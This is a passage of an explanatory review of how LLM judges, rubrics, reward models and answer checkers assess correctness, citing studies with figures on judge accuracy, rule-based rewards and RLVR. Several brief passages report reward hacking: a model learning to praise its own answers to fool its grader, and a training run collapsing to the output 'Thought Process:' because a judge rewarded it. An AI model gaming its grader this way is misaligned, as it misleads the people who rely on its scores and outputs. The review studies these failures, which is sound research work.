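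They also had trouble reproducing the original algorithm. On Alpaca, the accuracy of its labels rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46%, although Wen and colleagues had confirmed the settings. Other researchers told them they had similar problems. But one of Wen's co-authors had independently replicated the findings with separate code and a different model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. The general result does not depend on this algorithm, because much simpler methods performed almost as well on the same data.

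### When another feature is more prominent

GSM8K is a favourable case because few features of its solutions compete with correctness. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) added competing features. Each problem had one correct and one incorrect solution, and they altered one of the two at random. In one version, a character in the prompt agreed with the altered solution. In others, the altered solution had extra punctuation or a different tense.

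The altered tense changed the accuracy of most methods by less than two points, and the punctuation changed it by less than five. The character's agreement reduced it by more than ten points. The character agreed with the wrong solution as often as with the right one, so a method based only on correctness would have lost no accuracy.

Naming the criterion in the prompt was often not enough. Canavan and colleagues used a set of political statements and asked either whether a statement was factually correct or which political side it favoured. Even when the question was about facts, nearly all the methods gave answers that matched the political side better than they matched the facts. In Bayesian terms, the initial odds favoured the wrong rule. A few labelled statements for which the two rules give different answers might have corrected this, but methods that use no labels lack that evidence.

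### Solving a problem and grading an answer

Pointing a judge to correctness helps only if the judge can recognise a correct answer. Krumdick and colleagues found that a judge often can't when it could not have answered the question itself. According to *Enterprise AI Analysis*, a summary of their study on the website OwnYourAI, the study used 1,200 human-labelled responses, including answers to new questions about finance. The summary adds that good reference answers improved the grading and made judges less inclined to favour their own answers.

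Zheng and colleagues did a smaller experiment of this kind in 2023, when they introduced MT-Bench. GPT-4 graded pairs of answers to ten mathematics questions, seeing each pair in both orders. It made mistakes in 14 of the 20 gradings with the ordinary prompt, and in three when it also had a reference answer. GPT-4 had written the reference answers itself, before seeing the answers it graded. It could evidently solve many of these problems but had been misled by the wrong solutions it was grading.

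A reference answer can therefore give a weak judge information it could not have worked out, or keep a capable judge from being misled by a plausible argument. An improvement with a reference doesn't show which happened, unless the judge wrote the reference itself.

### Learning to check without learning to solve

Prompted judges tend to grade answers poorly when they can't solve the problem themselves, but this limit doesn't apply to every language model. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) proved in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* that a language model can learn to tell right answers from wrong ones while remaining almost unable to produce a right one.

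Their theorem concerns implicit reward models, which use the same score as Few-Shot Preference Optimization, with the same constant β. It shows that such a model can score every correct answer at least δ above every incorrect one even if training raises the total probability of correct answers by no more than a factor of e^(δ/β). With δ and β both 0.1, that factor is 2.7. A model that found a correct answer once in a million attempts before training could then rank every correct answer above every incorrect one and still find a correct answer less than three times in a million.

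Razin and colleagues tested this on Hamiltonian cycles, routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start. Finding such a route can be very hard, but checking one only requires confirming that each point is connected to the next. They trained a small language model, Pythia-1B, on pairs of routes, one valid and one invalid, both as an implicit reward model and with an ordinary scoring layer. On new pairs, the implicit model chose the valid route 99.3% of the time, and the version with the scoring layer did so 98.0% of the time. When asked for a route, the implicit model never produced a valid one, even for networks in its training data.

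So a judge need not be able to solve a problem to judge answers to it. But the theorem guarantees only that suitable weights exist, not that they can be found from a few demonstrations. The experiment also used ordinary training, and every candidate route listed all the points, so a route could fail only by joining two unconnected points. A mathematical proof can fail in many ways, and following a difficult step often takes much the same knowledge as writing it. Some mathematical answers are easier to check, as the routes were. A judge who cannot solve √(x + 6) = x can still substitute −2 and see that it fails.

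Razin and colleagues set out mainly to explain why implicit reward models often rank new responses worse than ordinary scorers do. They conclude that implicit reward models depend more on the particular words of a response. After training on general chat data, these models did worse than ordinary scorers on paraphrased or translated responses, but about as well or better on mathematics and code. So a reward model's design can affect what it learns from a set of labels, regardless of the underlying language model's capabilities.

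### From easy problems to harder ones

If a model already has a general notion of truth, labels on easy problems might be enough to identify it, and the model could then grade harder work that people can't label reliably. The most recent tests, by Canavan and colleagues, used probes. A probe computes a weighted sum of a network's internal state, much as a reward model's scoring layer does, but the rest of the network stays fixed, so the probe can use only what the network already represents.

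The probe was trained only on statements about which of two numbers is larger, then used on much harder tasks. One task was to score safe sequences of computer commands above malicious ones. With the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, a random safe sequence outscored a random malicious one 87% of the time. With the eight-billion-parameter version it was 67%, although another method reached 75% on the same model. The labels were the same for both model sizes, so the difference between 87% and 67% came from the language model.

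On GSM8K, the character who agreed with a solution also interfered with probes trained on easy statements. Number comparisons contain no such character, so they could not train the probes to ignore a character's agreement.

The probes' scores also did not show when a question had no right answer. Canavan and colleagues mixed GSM8K solutions with political opinions, which should have received scores in the middle of the range. Several methods ranked the solutions well, but with every method the scores for opinions varied nearly as much as those for mathematics. A reward model with the same fault would give confident scores to work it could not judge.

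These experiments are only a partial guide to reward models. The probes gave verdicts without writing any reasoning, and Canavan and colleagues did not use them to train a language model. Even the hard tasks had known answers, which are needed to measure accuracy, and none of the tasks resembles grading a research proof that experts dispute.

### Judges with a rubric and a reference solution

A reference solution and a detailed marking scheme should make it easier for a judge to understand the criterion and do much of the checking. Mao, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *RealMath-Eval* on 224 handwritten answers from high-school examinations, 16 for each of 14 problems, on topics including sequences, derivatives and conic sections. Experts had marked every answer. Each judge received the problem, the student's answer and a reference solution with the points for each stage.

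The table shows how often the judges' marks differed from the experts' by two points or more. For the second column of results, the prompt also contained two marked answers to the same problem, one good and one poor. The last column is for language models' answers to the same problems.

| Judge | Student answers | Student answers, with two marked examples | Machine-written answers |
|---|---|---|---|
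| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 26.3% | 27.5% | 17.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 28.7% | 26.0% | 12.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 41.1% | not reported | 26.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48.7% | not reported | 43.4% |

A second human grader re-marked 50 of the student answers and was never two points away from the original mark. With a sample of 50, the true rate of such disagreements could still be as high as 6%, but that is far below the rate for any of the judges. Newer models may do better than these four. The last column is more relevant to training a language model, since a reward model scores machine-written answers.

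Many of the least accurate marks were too generous, and in some of those cases the judge had found the error. One student replaced 2 sin x cos x, which equals sin 2x, with 2 sin 2x. Gemini 3 Pro labelled this a major error but gave the answer 11 points out of 14. The expert gave it 2, because the rest of the work concerned the wrong function. Another student claimed that a sequence was geometric after checking only its first three terms. Gemini identified this and a later mistake in a sum, but gave 10 points where the expert gave 5.

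The instructions may have contributed, since the judge had to award partial credit and reward correct reasoning "even if presentation could be improved", while the experts took off many points for missing steps. Gemini did worse when Mao and colleagues told it to verify each step before marking, with large disagreements rising from 28.7% to 34.8%. If it had mainly been overlooking errors, more careful checking should have helped. Mao and colleagues likewise attribute the cases they describe more to the judge's marking policy than to its ability to find errors.

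Demonstrations ought to be able to correct a wrong marking policy, yet the two marked answers changed very little. Two examples may be too few. They may also have been the wrong two, because a good answer and a poor one show only the ends of the scale, and most of marking is deciding how many marks to deduct for a particular gap. A set of answers chosen to show strict deductions would be a better test, but Mao and colleagues did not run one.

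### Where examples help

The usefulness of examples depends on whether the judge is applying the right criterion and whether it can check the work.

| | The judge can check the work | The judge cannot check the work |
|---|---|---|
| **It already applies the right criterion** | Examples add little. On chat replies, one random label did almost as well as true ones. | A few examples add little. The judge needs a reference answer, a tool, much more training or a stronger base model. |
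| **It applies the wrong criterion** | Examples can help a great deal, as with flipped safety labels. | Examples can change what the judge looks for, but its verdicts remain unreliable. |

Examples are most valuable in the lower left cell, which includes the sun poems and judges that can find an error in a long solution but still prefer it for its length. The lenient marking of examination answers seems to belong there in part, so the failure of two examples in that case suggests that a judge may need more examples or better ones.

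The small scorers that hardly improved on RM-Bench's mathematics probably belong on the right. A few examples can even be harmful there, because a judge that picks up a shortcut from them may appear to have learned to check mathematics.

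## Written rules and rubrics

A developer can also state the criterion in words. The sentence "correctness counts and length does not" settles a question that eight labelled pairs may leave open. But a written rule can be vague, and judges don't always follow it, as the experiment with political statements showed. As with demonstrations, the judge still has to check whether each answer is correct.

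### OpenAI's rule-based rewards

*Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI used written rules to train a chatbot to refuse dangerous requests politely and answer harmless ones. The researchers had found that people's labels conveyed a detailed policy poorly. In one experiment, some labellers ranking replies about self-harm favoured those with the phone number of a US suicide hotline, which would not have helped users in other countries. Correcting such a mistake often requires new labels. In earlier methods, a language model labelled replies under general instructions, such as to choose the less harmful one, but the instructions did not specify what counted as harmful.

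Mu and colleagues split their policy into propositions, which are true-or-false statements about a reply. Examples are that the reply contains a short apology, that it says the chatbot cannot comply, and that it criticises the user's morals. Rules then rank combinations of these propositions. If the chatbot should refuse a request, a refusal without judgmental language ranks highest, a judgmental refusal ranks lower, and a reply that complies ranks lowest.

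A language model acts as the grader. For each proposition, its prompt contains a description of the policy and a few examples, and it answers yes or no. The probability of "yes" becomes a feature φ_i. The total reward for a reply c to a prompt p is

R_total(p, c) = R_ordinary(p, c) + Σ_i w_i φ_i(p, c),

where R_ordinary comes from a reward model trained only on helpfulness and the w_i are weights. Suppose the weight for judgmental language is −2. If the grader gives a probability of 0.95 to the reply that calls a customer an idiot and 0.05 to the polite one, the rude reply loses 1.9 points and the polite one 0.1. The polite reply then wins unless the ordinary reward favours the rude one by more than 1.8.

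The method needed few human labels. The team labelled 518 replies by hand and used them to improve the grader's prompts. To fit the weights, they had a language model write replies whose ranking they knew in advance. For a request that the chatbot should refuse, the model wrote a perfect refusal, two refusals with faults such as judgmental language, and one reply with the forbidden content.

Mu and colleagues measured success with an F1 score, which is high only if the chatbot is both safe and useful. The chatbot trained with the rules scored 97.1, compared with 91.7 for one trained on human safety labels. The two were about equally safe, but the one trained with the rules refused far fewer harmless requests. A baseline trained only for helpfulness scored 95.8, just 1.3 points below the chatbot trained with the rules.

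The method depends on the grader's accuracy. Mean accuracy on the propositions rose with model size, from 44% to 68%, 75% and 94%. These figures may be slightly too high, because they come from the same 518 replies that the team used to improve the prompts. Mu and colleagues also observed that language models are more accurate when answering specific questions, such as whether a text contains an apology, than when rating a reply against a whole policy.

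Correctness is harder to split up in this way. One of the propositions is that the reply gives a complete and accurate response to the request, and a grader can't judge that from the wording alone. (The reward used to train DeepSeek-R1 in mathematics was also "rule-based", but there a program applied the rule by matching answers.)

### Deriving a rubric from 70 pairs

OpenAI's researchers had to write their rules themselves. In *From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2025) instead use a language model to derive a rubric from labelled pairs. Like a few-shot reward model, their method starts from demonstrations, but it turns them into text that a person can read and edit.

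For each pair, the language model Qwen3-32B writes a rubric that explains why the preferred response is better, then judges the same pair using that rubric. If it picks the wrong response, it revises the rubric and tries again, up to ten times. On HelpSteer3, a dataset of people's preferences between chat replies, revision raised the share of rubrics that led the model to the right response in their own pair from 86% to 96%. This check does little to rule out shortcuts, though. If the preferred response is shorter, a rubric that rewards brevity will pass.

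The resulting rubrics overlap a great deal, so software selects a varied subset. An embedding model turns each rubric into a vector, and rubrics with similar meanings get similar vectors. The software adds one rubric at a time, always taking the one that most increases the coding rate,

C = ½ log det( I + EᵀE / (ε²|R|) ).

Here the columns of E are the vectors, |R| is the number of rubrics in the set, I is the identity matrix, and ε is a tolerance, set to 0.5. The determinant grows with the volume the vectors span. If every vector has length 1, a single rubric has a coding rate of 0.80. Adding an exact copy leaves the rate at 0.80, while adding an unrelated rubric, whose vector is at right angles to the first, raises it to 1.10. Adding a copy of either rubric to that pair lowers the rate to 1.07, because |R| increases but variety doesn't.

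Xie and colleagues processed ten pairs at a time and planned to stop when two batches in a row added almost nothing to the set of rubrics. They reached that point after 70 pairs, with about 60 rubrics, which they then grouped under five headings: factual accuracy, compliance with the user's requirements, clarity and structure, coverage, and fidelity to context.

They tested the result on RewardBench 2, a successor to RewardBench in which a judge typically has to pick the best of four responses. With the rubric, Qwen3-8B scored 80.91%. A version of Skywork-Reward-V2 built on the same model scored 78.20% after training on 26 million pairs, about 370,000 times as many as the rubric used. This comparison overstates the rubric's effect, because Qwen3-8B already scored 74.37% without one, and the judge also reasoned before each verdict and took a majority vote of ten. Another Skywork model, built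 on Llama and trained on more data, scored 86.50%.

The more informative comparison is between different prompts for the same judge. The table shows accuracy on RewardBench 2.

| What the judge's prompt contained | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B | Claude 4 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rubric | 74.37% | 75.55% | 86.70% |
| Five demonstrations | 72.57% | 75.24% | 84.89% |
| Instructions written by people for the benchmark Arena-Hard | 78.93% | 83.22% | 84.99% |
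| The derived rubric | 80.91% | 82.27% | 86.90% |

Five demonstrations slightly lowered the accuracy of all three judges, while the rubric raised it a lot for the two Qwen judges and very slightly for Claude. The comparison is uneven because the rubric drew on 70 pairs and there were only five demonstrations. Still, the same kind of information seems to have been more useful to the Qwen judges as written criteria than as examples. The instructions written for Arena-Hard worked nearly as well as the rubric for one Qwen judge and slightly better for the other. Much of the benefit may therefore come from having good written criteria, whatever their source.

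The rubric also seems less likely than a trained scorer to reward padding. Xie and colleagues used judgments made with the rubric to train Qwen2.5-7B, and correcting the Arena-Hard scores for style raised the model's win rate from 54.2% to 57.0%. When a Skywork reward model replaced the rubric in training, the same correction lowered the win rate from 55.1% to 50.3%.

### Few criteria, many checks

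Xie and colleagues explain the small number of pairs by arguing that human preferences are "governed by a compact set of latent rubrics". After 70 pairs, the rest of the data mostly repeats the same principles. In support, they report that rubrics derived from people's labels and from GPT-4's labels worked about equally well. The early stop is weaker evidence, because the coding rate measures variety of wording, and two rubrics with similar wording may still catch different errors.

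If correctness followed the same pattern, the rubric should help with mathematics too. Xie and colleagues give separate scores by subject for Qwen3-32B.

| Test | Without rubric | With rubric |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2: safety | 77.13% | 87.47% |
| RewardBench 2: factuality | 65.68% | 74.53% |
| RewardBench 2: mathematics | 85.79% | 86.34% |
| RM-Bench: chat | 70.37% | 77.00% |
| RM-Bench: code | 74.90% | 76.95% |
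| RM-Bench: mathematics | 89.29% | 91.89% |
| RM-Bench: mathematics, hard comparisons | 85.44% | 89.98% |

The rubric made almost no difference to accuracy in mathematics on RewardBench 2. *RM-OPD* (Su, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reports 183 mathematics problems in that benchmark, so the gain is one problem. The gain on RM-Bench is larger, especially on the hard comparisons, where the wrong solution has the more attractive style. This suggests that the rubric led the judge to give more weight to content and less to style. The rubric contains nothing specific to mathematics, and Qwen3-32B was already right in 89% of these comparisons without it.

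The explanation therefore covers only part of judging correctness. The rubric already includes correctness under factual accuracy, but no short list of headings supplies the many checks a judge needs to apply it. Xie and colleagues accept a similar point when they describe their method as multiplying a judge's ability, not replacing it. The same rubric raised Llama-3.1-8B's score on RewardBench 2 only from 43.80% to 45.36%.

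A rubric derived from chat can also be irrelevant in mathematics. When Xie and colleagues removed one rubric heading at a time, accuracy on chat preferences fell most without clarity and structure, by 7.1 points, compared with 4.4 points without factual accuracy. The checks under clarity and structure include headings and numbered steps, and the long solution to √(x + 6) = x has many of both. They also include conciseness, which favours the short solution, but none of these checks tests whether −2 is a root.

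### Rubrics that mislead the judge

In *C2*, Kawabata and Sugawara (2026) studied having a language model write a new rubric for each pair of responses. Each rubric consists of some reasoning and a list of yes-or-no questions. They trained Tulu3-8B and Qwen3-8B as judges that reason before giving a verdict, and had the original version of each model write the rubrics. Across four benchmarks, these rubrics lowered the Tulu judge's average accuracy from 55.0% to 52.8% and raised the Qwen judge's from 74.7% to 75.6%.

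Most of the rubrics barely changed the judge's confidence in the right answer. To test whether the judges were ignoring them, Kawabata and Sugawara had GPT-5 rate the quality of several rubrics for each pair. They then selected 300 pairs from the hard part of RM-Bench that each had at least one rubric GPT-5 rated high and one it rated low.

| Rubric in the prompt | Tulu judge | Qwen judge |
|---|---|---|
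| None | 50.3% | 61.0% |
| Chosen at random | 48.3% | 62.4% |
| Rated high | 58.5% | 74.7% |
| Rated low | 39.6% | 49.3% |

The judges were clearly using the rubrics, because poor rubrics made both judges much worse. The benefit of good rubrics is harder to interpret, because GPT-5 rated each rubric partly on how well it distinguished the preferred response from the rejected one. Some rubrics may have been rated highly just because they favoured the preferred response. A developer judging new responses would have no preference labels to select rubrics this way.

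Kawabata and Sugawara's remedy is to train the rubric writer and the judge together. For each labelled pair, they sample 16 rubrics and measure how much each one changes the log odds that a judge gives to the right answer. The writer learns to produce rubrics like the most helpful one and to avoid those like the most misleading one. The judge learns to classify rubrics as helpful or misleading, and it gives its verdict without the misleading ones. This raised the Qwen judge's accuracy on RM-Bench from 81.3% to 87.8%, but the Tulu judge's only from 64.9% to 65.6%.

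Rubrics from a larger model, Qwen3-32B, helped the Tulu judge much more, raising its average across the four benchmarks from 55.0% to 70.4%. If the larger model was given both responses, as the rubric writers in this method are, it may have identified the better one and included that conclusion in the rubric's reasoning and questions. The judge would then have received part of the answer as well as a criterion.

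### Errors that appear during training

A rubric can work well at the start of training and fail later, because the language model's faults change while the rubric stays the same. Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025), in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, give the example of a question about how to test for carbon dioxide. The rubric awards nine points for mentioning that limewater turns milky. An answer that mentions this gets full marks even if it goes on to give irrelevant details about solubility. They also cite an experiment in which a language model learned to praise its own answers and often fooled the grader with sentences such as "The following advice is the most relevant".

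Their method adds criteria as training proceeds. For each prompt, the current language model writes eight responses and an earlier version writes another eight. A second language model, o3-mini, compares the responses in pairs, looks for differences that the rubric does not cover, and turns these into new weighted criteria. Removing duplicates leaves about eight new criteria per prompt.

Rezaei and colleagues prove that the error in a training update is at most proportional to the total weight of the criteria missing from the rubric. But their definition of the true reward uses the grader's own verdict on each criterion, so the result does not account for a grader that wrongly accepts a false step.

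Compared with training on fixed rubrics written by people, training on general prompts with the added criteria raised the win rate on AlpacaEval, an automatic chat test, from 46.4% to 55.0%. When the training used expert questions in science and mathematics, the added criteria raised accuracy on GSM8K's school problems only from 79.9% to 80.5%, a difference of about eight problems out of 1,319. The language model had scored 79.2% before any of this training. GSM8K is an indirect test of training on expert questions, but the result gives no sign that missing criteria limited the language model's performance in school mathematics.

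### A nearly complete rule for mathematics

Instructions for grading mathematics can leave out very little, as do those Su and colleagues wrote while training a generative reward model to judge mathematics, code and safety. Their instructions make the correctness of the final answer decisive, however polished the derivation looks. Before comparing two solutions, the grader must "work the problem yourself and pin down the answer you believe is correct". It must then test the answers against the problem's constraints and look for faults such as sign errors, double-counting and extraneous solutions. Even if both solutions give the same answer, the grader must check it, since both may contain the same mistake.

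The phrase "extraneous solutions" exactly describes the false root of √(x + 6) = x. A grader that followed all these instructions would judge almost any pair of solutions correctly. But a grader that can't solve the problem can't follow the first instruction, and rewording it would not help. The safety instructions differ because they contain decisions that a capable judge could not have been sure of. One is that refusing a harmless request counts as a real failure, even if the request sounds alarming.

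Su and colleagues' experiment is consistent with this difference, though it tests the instructions only indirectly. They trained three copies of a small reasoning model as specialist teachers, one for each subject, then trained a student to match the teachers' probabilities for each token of its judgments. Only the teachers saw the instructions. Including the instructions raised the student's average accuracy by 1.7 points, with the largest gain on safety and the smallest on mathematics. The student's judgments also became about a quarter longer, so it may have been checking more.

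Training on 25,000 labelled pairs of mathematics solutions had a much larger effect, raising the mathematics teacher's average accuracy from 73.7% to 86.9%. This teacher had probably learned much of what the instructions contain before it received them. The same pairs helped a weaker starting model less. On RM-Bench's mathematics, they raised the reasoning model from 82.5% to 90.3%, but the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B only from 60.0% to 65.2%.

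One of their examples shows the work that the instructions leave to the grader. The problem is to find (r/s)³, where r and s are non-zero numbers and 1/(r + s) = 1/r + 1/s. Two solutions both reach r² + rs + s² = 0. The longer one sets x = r/s, obtains x² + x + 1 = 0 and correctly concludes that x³ = 1. The shorter one rewrites the equation as (r + s)² = 0 and concludes that r = −s, which gives an answer of −1. This is wrong because (r + s)² equals r² + 2rs + s², and r = −s would also make the left side of the original equation undefined.

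A judge trained on the three subjects together, without teachers, chose the shorter solution because it was concise. It also described the longer solution as correct, although the two give different answers. The student trained by Su and colleagues found that no real numbers satisfy the equation, questioned whether there was a solution, and moved on to complex numbers before multiplying out the square and finding the error. The student's prompt contained no instructions. Su and colleagues selected this example, so it can't show how often the student succeeds.

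### Rubrics for a single problem

Someone writing a rubric for a specific problem can do some of the checking in advance. For √(x + 6) = x, the rubric might give one point for the answer x = 3 and another for rejecting −2 because it does not satisfy the original equation. A grader could then apply the rubric without solving the equation.

Rezaei and colleagues make this an explicit aim. Their instructions for generating rubrics require each criterion to contain enough detail for an "uninformed grader" to check it without outside knowledge. "Names a 2010 Nobel Prize winner" is a bad criterion because the grader would have to know who won, while a good one lists the acceptable names.

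One of their expert rubrics concerns a plan for making the compound 1,1,4,4-tetramethylcyclohexane from glyoxal. Four of its 20 criteria outline the synthesis, giving five points each for a valid step that extends the carbon chain, one that forms a diene, one that closes a six-membered ring and one that adds hydrogen to the ring. Other criteria deduct points for particular mistakes, such as ten for a geometrically impossible structure. A general rubric might only require a chemically sound plan, leaving the grader to work out the rest.

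This kind of rubric is close to a reference answer divided into parts, and somebody has to write a new one for every problem. Experts wrote 33,554 criteria for the 1,864 expert questions in the training set, an average of 18 per question. The steps in the glyoxal rubric can't be used to grade a different synthesis, whereas Su and colleagues' instructions apply to any mathematics problem.

The grader still has to decide whether a response meets each criterion. Rezaei and colleagues compared several language models with human graders, using a measure on which 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The models averaged 0.81 on general questions and 0.77 on expert ones. In *RealMath-Eval*, judges marked too generously even when they had a marking scheme and a reference solution.

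Words such as "valid" cause part of the difficulty. The glyoxal rubric allows any valid step that forms a diene, so the grader has to know enough chemistry to recognise one. If the rubric named a single reaction, a grader who knew no chemistry could apply it, but would reject a correct synthesis that used another reaction. Rubrics for proofs have the same problem, because a proof can be sound without containing any of the steps the rubric's writer expected.

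## Programs that check answers and run tests

Many mathematics problems have one short answer, so a developer can store that answer and have a program compare it with the language model's. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains the model on the results of such checks.

For the problem √(x + 6) = x, the stored reference answer is 3. The language model writes several solutions and puts the final answer to each in a box. A program called an answer checker copies the text from the box, cleans up its formatting and compares it with "3". A solution with "3" in its box gets a reward of 1, and one with "x = 3 or x = −2" gets 0. For a programming problem, the checker runs the model's code on a suite of tests instead and typically gives 1 only if every test passes. An algorithm such as GRPO then makes the model more likely to produce the rewarded solutions. Hong and colleagues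 compared their few-shot reward model with an exact-match reward of this kind.

### DeepSeek's two rules

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) made the method popular. The Chinese company DeepSeek took a large base model, skipped the usual stage of imitating written solutions, and trained it with two rules. The accuracy rule rewards a final answer that matches the reference, or code that passes the tests. The format rule rewards the model for putting its reasoning between two markers, separate from the answer. DeepSeek added the two rewards with equal weight, and neither depends on whether the reasoning is sound.

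At each training step, the model wrote 16 solutions to each of 32 problems, for a total of more than five million solutions over 10,400 steps. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

DeepSeek says it did not use a learned reward model on these tasks because it had observed that language models learn to exploit such models during large-scale training, and because retraining the reward models takes a lot of computing and complicates the process. It did train reward models for helpfulness and safety, where it had no rule to apply, using 66,000 preference pairs and 106,000 labelled prompts. It used the preference rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because longer training with them could lead to reward hacking.

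An answer checker tests only whether an answer matches the reference for that one problem, and has no general criterion of correctness. Unlike a few-shot reward model, it can't learn a shortcut such as length from examples, but the developer needs a reference answer or test suite for every training problem. The language model, not the checker, has to generalise to problems without stored answers.

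### Training on a single problem

A language model can sometimes generalise from a single training problem. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small model specialised in mathematics, on one geometry problem. Its accuracy on MATH500 rose from 36.0% to 73.6%, and its average over six mathematics benchmarks rose from 17.6% to 35.7%. Training on 1,209 problems, including that one, gave 73.6% and 35.9%.

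Another problem that worked well concerns wind pressure on a sail, which is proportional to the sail's area and the cube of the wind's speed. The solver has to find the speed that produces a given pressure. That speed is the cube root of 2,048, or about 12.7, so the reference answer of 12.8 is slightly wrong. Before any training, the model answered 12.7 in 58% of its attempts, so it had little algebra to learn from the problem.

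One problem still provides a great deal of feedback. Each training step used 128 copies of the sail problem with eight solutions to each, so the checker checked 1,024 solutions per step and about 1.9 million over 1,860 steps. Within 100 steps the model solved the sail problem almost every time, but its accuracy on other problems kept rising long after that. By the end, its solutions to the sail problem were full of multilingual gibberish, while its solutions to the test problems remained readable.

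Wang and colleagues also tested how much of the gain required a correct answer.

| Use of the sail problem | Accuracy on MATH500 |
|---|---|
| Not used | 36.0% |
| Shown in the prompt with a solution, no training | 59.0% |
| Training, with a reward for any answer the program could read | 65.4% |
| Training, with a reward for the answer 12.8 | 72.8% |

Rewarding any readable answer produced 29.4 points, or 80%, of the 36.8-point gain. The untrained model often repeated itself until it ran out of space, so learning to finish with an answer helped a lot. Accuracy on MATH500 still reached 57.0% when the model was rewarded for answering 4, a badly wrong answer that it could learn to give.

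The gain was much smaller for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which rose from 40.8% to 45.8% with the sail problem and to 43.2% with all 1,209 problems. Putting the solved problem in the prompt of a larger Qwen mathematics model raised its accuracy from 51.0% to 75.4% without any training, close to the 79.2% it reached with training. Wang and colleagues conclude that the base model already had the ability to reason. *One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) reports that training on a single well-chosen mathematics problem also improves results in physics, chemistry and biology.

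### Gains from random rewards

Some models improve even when the reward is unrelated to the answer. Shao and colleagues (2025) rewarded solutions by Qwen2.5-Math-7B at random. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that this raised the model's accuracy on MATH500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Llama models improved little or got worse.

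One explanation is that Qwen's training data included the test problems. When researchers gave it the first 60% of each MATH500 problem, it could complete the text of 54.6% of them, while Llama 3.1 8B completed 3.8%. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) repeated the random-reward experiment with the same two models, found the same contrast, and attributed the gains to this contamination. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) also attributes them to memorised shortcuts. Gupta and Joshi report that only correct rewards gave stable gains on a benchmark that could not have been in Qwen's training data.

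Memorised problems may not explain everything. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) points out that Qwen's mathematics models are very sensitive to the format of the prompt, so a low starting score may understate what they can do. In *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), researchers trained an early version of OLMo-2, a model from a different family, with random rewards on strings of random tokens. When the strings came with an instruction to solve a mathematics problem, the model's accuracy on held-out problems rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. The strings contained no mathematics to learn from, so the training must have made an existing ability easier to use.

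One training problem can therefore be enough when the language model already has most of the ability and a program checks its answers. But these experiments don't show that one example could teach a reward model to judge correctness, because the program checked all the answers. They do show that large gains by Qwen models on old benchmarks are weak evidence that any given reward works.

### Correct answers rejected and wrong ones accepted

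Comparing two answers is hard because the same number can be written in different ways, such as "1/2" and "0.5". *Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) tested four widely used checkers on reference answers that had been rewritten without changing their mathematical meaning, so every rejection was an error. The best checker accepted 95.2% of the rewrites. The worst, one setting of the popular library Math-Verify, accepted 53.8%. Math-Verify's default setting accepted 79.9%, and the two settings disagreed on half of the rewrites. Spacing and punctuation, such as a full stop after the answer, caused 93% of the default setting's failures. Language models don't write all these variants equally often, so the figures don't show how many answers a checker would reject in practice.

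*From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) tested rule-based checkers on real answers from language models. An answer that a checker accepted was almost certainly correct. But the checkers accepted only 92% of correct answers from models that reason at length, 78% on a harder set of problems, and less than 60% in general science. They did worse with stronger models, which can solve problems whose answers take more complicated forms. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of 226,000 rejected answers, which found that 38.5% were correct.

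Rule-based checkers occasionally accept wrong answers too. One of the four that Xin tested treats two numbers as equal if they differ by at most 0.01%. It rejected every answer that was off by one when the reference answer was below 10,000, and accepted every such answer when the reference was 10,000 or more. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) compares several checkers and chooses Math-Verify, but warns that it can fail on unusual formats and on problems with more than one answer.

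A developer can instead have a language model compare each answer with the reference. It will usually treat 1/2 and 0.5 as equal, but it may accept far more wrong answers than a rule-based checker. Gupta and Joshi report a comparison on MATH500 in which a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a language model rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. Some LLM judges can approve a response that consists only of a colon. In one training run, 94% of the trained model's outputs became the words "Thought Process:" because the judge rewarded them.

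### How often an accepted answer is right

Suppose a checker accepts 90% of correct answers and 5% of wrong ones, and a share s of the language model's answers is correct. By Bayes' rule, the share of accepted answers that are correct is

0.9s / (0.9s + 0.05(1 − s)).

| Answers that are correct | Correct and accepted | Wrong and accepted | Accepted answers that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45% | 2.5% | 95% |
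| 20% | 18% | 4% | 82% |
| 5% | 4.5% | 4.75% | 49% |
| 1% | 0.9% | 4.95% | 15% |

The checker is equally good in every row, but on hard problems the model gives so many wrong answers that even a small share of them outnumbers the correct ones. For 90% of accepted answers to be right when the model solves 1% of problems, the checker could accept only about one in a thousand wrong answers.

High accuracy among accepted answers may therefore not carry over to harder problems. Suppose a model solves 80% of its problems and a checker accepts 90% of the correct answers. If 99% of the accepted answers are right, the checker accepts about 3.6% of the wrong ones. If the model solved 1% of problems and the checker's error rates stayed the same, only 20% of accepted answers would be right.

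This matters most to someone who keeps the accepted answers, for instance to publish them or use them as training data. Reinforcement learning can tolerate more error. With the checker in the table, a correct answer earns 0.9 on average and a wrong one 0.05, so training still favours correct answers, even at a success rate of 1%. According to Gupta and Joshi, random errors weaken the training signal by a factor equal to the difference between the two averages, here 0.85. In one experiment, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH500 with the rewards flipped for 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% without flipping. Llama 3.1 8B, however, collapsed when 30% were flipped.

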